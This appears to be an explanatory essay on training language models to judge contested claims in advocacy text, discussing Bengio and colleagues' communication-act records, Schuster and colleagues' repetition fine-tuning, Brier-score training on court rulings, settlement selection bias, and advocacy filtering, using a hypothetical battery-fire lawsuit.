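Bengio and colleagues argue that everyone can accept "this person said that torture is wrong" as a fact, whatever they think about the moral claim. This is their reply to the objection that sorting text this way means taking a position on whether contested claims, especially moral ones, can be true or false. They promise accuracy only for claims that have a definite truth value, and many claims in lawsuits don't obviously qualify. For example, "The D4 is unreasonably dangerous" combines a question about heat with a legal standard, and someone would have to separate the two before asking for a probability.

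Another objection is that almost all text outside mathematics and science consists of communication acts, so the Predictor would get little training in judging facts. The reply is that the hidden variables provide this training in every subject, and scientific measurements provide it directly. Bengio and colleagues also expect facts about the world to be the best explanation of what people say, because one fact can explain many statements by different people. They describe this as a premise that needs to be tested by experiment. It looks weakest for advocacy, where an author's interests may explain a statement just as well as the facts do. If the data contains little besides the two parties' statements, the Predictor ought to remain uncertain about the cause of Harlow's fire.

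They also accept that nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly. Their accuracy results hold only as data and computing power grow without limit, so with finite resources they recommend wide safety margins and sometimes having the system give no answer. The analysis also excludes data chosen to steer the system, so its results don't cover propaganda sites written for AI models.

The most immediate problem is converting ordinary text into records. Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Court papers would be hard to convert correctly. For example, a converter that overlooked the caveat about allegations near the start of the Starbuck opinion would record Starbuck's claims as the judge's own statements. Records also don't show what a speaker left out. If Harlow's lawyer cites three inspection reports out of ten, the record of each citation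 is accurate, but the Predictor would have to learn from many other cases how lawyers choose what to cite.

The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, though Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on converted data would be a useful experiment. Rewriting documents for ordinary next-word training would be a weaker version of the idea. After "Harlow's complaint said that", training would still make "this defect caused the fire" more probable, and nothing would make the model estimate separately whether the defect was the cause. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

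### Training against repetition

Fine-tuning a model to ignore repetition is a much smaller change, and researchers have already tried it. Schuster and colleagues found that showing a table twice could reverse a model's preference between two sources, and they trained Gemma 3 4B to ignore the second copy. They used two versions of the model, a fixed teacher and a student trained to imitate it. The teacher sees each of two conflicting tables once. The student sees the same tables, sometimes with one repeated, and training pushes it toward the teacher's answer either way.

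Suppose the teacher gives the government's table a probability of 60 percent. When a social media user's table appears twice, the untrained student might give the government's table only 30 percent, and training moves it back toward 60. The quantity that training pushes down is

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The larger weight teaches the student to ignore copies. The smaller one keeps it from losing its original preferences between sources, and a final 200 training steps use that part alone.

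The training examples named newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test named governments and social media users, which hadn't appeared in training. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven runs. The effect of repetition is how far a second copy of the rival table moved the model's preference.

| Government's table against | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
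|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| A social media user's table | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

When the rival table had no source, repetition lost 79 percent of its effect, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its preference for the government. When the rival table came from a social media user, repetition lost 78 percent of its effect, and the preference for the government grew. The trained model was also prompted to consider the sources, so these figures reflect both the training and the prompt.

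The method keeps a model's original preferences, including any undue trust in institutions. The repeated tables were also identical, whereas forty reporters would each describe Harlow's complaint in their own words. A student model trained to ignore rewordings too might ignore real corroboration, such as a second fire investigator who independently examined the garage and reached the same conclusion. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on other kinds of conflict or in more realistic settings.

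It also deals only with copies in a prompt, so it would not stop a model from absorbing an allegation that appears forty times in its pretraining data.

### Learning from how cases came out

Experiments on implicit meta-learning suggest that a model learns which sources to trust when its training data shows which ones turned out to be right. Court cases could supply such data. A developer would give a model both sides' briefs and exhibits, hide the ruling, and ask how likely it is that the court found the cell spacing caused the fire. Training would then score the answer against the ruling and make better-scoring answers more likely.

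The score has to reward honest probabilities. If the model just earned a point for naming the right winner, it would gain nothing by distinguishing a 55 percent case from a 95 percent one. The Brier score avoids this by charging a penalty of

(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the court made the finding and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that courts make the finding in 70 percent of cases like Harlow's.

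| Model's answer | Penalty if the court makes the finding | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest answer has the lowest average penalty. This holds for any true frequency q, because the average penalty works out to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the model can reduce only the second part, which is zero when p = q. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. A model that always took the more persuasive brief at its word would lose heavily whenever that brief turned out to be wrong.

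*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this score to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a model the same way to predict rulings from opposing briefs. Some legal benchmarks use briefs for other purposes. *BriefMe* (2025) has models summarize arguments, complete them and find relevant cases, and a judge model rates the writing from "Ineffective" to "Exemplary Legal Argument". Training a model to raise that rating would make it a better advocate but wouldn't penalize it for arguing well for something false.

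### What a ruling can't teach

The disputes that reach judgment are not typical. Suppose that 1,000 people sue battery makers, and that 600 of their allegations are true. The companies settle 95 percent of the cases with true allegations, to avoid a public loss, and 80 percent of the others. That leaves 30 true allegations and 80 false ones for the courts. Even if the courts decide every case correctly, the model will learn that

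30 / (30 + 80) = 27%

of such allegations are true, when the right figure for all the lawsuits is 60 percent. It would then be too skeptical of a newly filed complaint. A developer could correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of case that usually settle, but would need to know how often true and false allegations settle. Confidential settlements hide exactly that.

Courts also make mistakes. Suppose the evidence makes it 95 percent likely that the cell spacing caused the fire, and courts get one in ten such questions wrong in either direction. The probability of a finding for Harlow is then

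0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

and the scoring rule rewards the model for answering 86, not 95. Random errors like these only make the model less confident than it should be. Systematic errors are worse. If judges tend to side with the party that has the better lawyer, the model will score well by learning to do the same, and an unjust habit of the courts will look like skill at weighing evidence.

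The central difficulty with scoring a model on judges' rulings is that a proper scoring rule makes it honest only about what judges decide. The judge's name, the law firms' reputations and the county where the case was filed might all predict rulings without bearing on what caused a fire. A developer could remove the names, though a large firm's writing style may still identify it. A better safeguard is to include disputes that something other than a court later settled, for example when a laboratory tested the product after both sides had filed their briefs. A model that predicts rulings well but does badly on these disputes has learned how judges decide rather than how to assess the facts.

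The model should also predict a specific finding of fact rather than who won, because a plaintiff may lose when the evidence was too weak or the suit came too late. Rulings on motions to dismiss can't be used for this because they contain no findings of fact. If courts read the model's predictions, those predictions may also influence the rulings later used to score them. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback in training Scientist AI, since it would reward a system for making its predictions come true. Using only cases that courts decided without seeing the model's predictions would avoid the problem.

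### Filtering advocacy out

A developer could instead remove advocacy before training, which takes less work than converting it and needs no new training method. Developers already filter web text for quality. Gao and colleagues compared their labels with a filter that kept the best 70 percent of a pool of documents. The filter raised the average score from 55.7 to 56.0 percent, while labels raised it to 56.7. However, the pool had already gone through the same filter once, which left less for a second pass to improve, and they recommend using both methods. A quality filter would also let through a lot of advocacy, since much of it is well written.

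A filter meant to remove advocacy would most easily recognize documents that are openly labeled as advocacy. Removing every document with a legal caption would delete Harlow's complaint and Denby's answer, but leave the forty news stories that repeat the complaint. The model might then never be trained on Denby's denial, and would be more likely to treat the allegation as true than without the filter. A filter that blocked official state media sites would likewise miss most copies of their articles on other sites.

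| Method | What the model still learns from Harlow's complaint | What happens with forty stories that repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The full text and its source | Each story carries its own newspaper's label |
| Communication acts | Each claim, as something Harlow said | They add little if the records show that they cite the complaint |
| Repetition fine-tuning | Whatever it learned before | They count for less, but only in a prompt |
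| Briefs with rulings | Both sides' arguments and the court's finding | They play no part unless someone adds them |
| Filtering | Nothing | They stay unless the filter catches them too |

Filtering also discards the evidence and admissions in advocacy texts. Bengio and colleagues argue that converting text into records loses no information, because the records keep what was said and add who said it. That is true only if the converter works, but even a crude label leaves the evidence in place. A model trained on no briefs would probably also be worse at reading the ones people paste into its prompts, because it would have had little chance to learn how lawyers select and phrase their claims.

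Removing copies is easier to justify than removing advocacy, since extra copies add little evidence. But Schuster and colleagues warn against removing them without regard to sources. A program that kept one version at random might delete a legal complaint and keep a news story that never mentions it. It would be safer to keep the complaint, a note of who repeated it, and any story that adds its own reporting.
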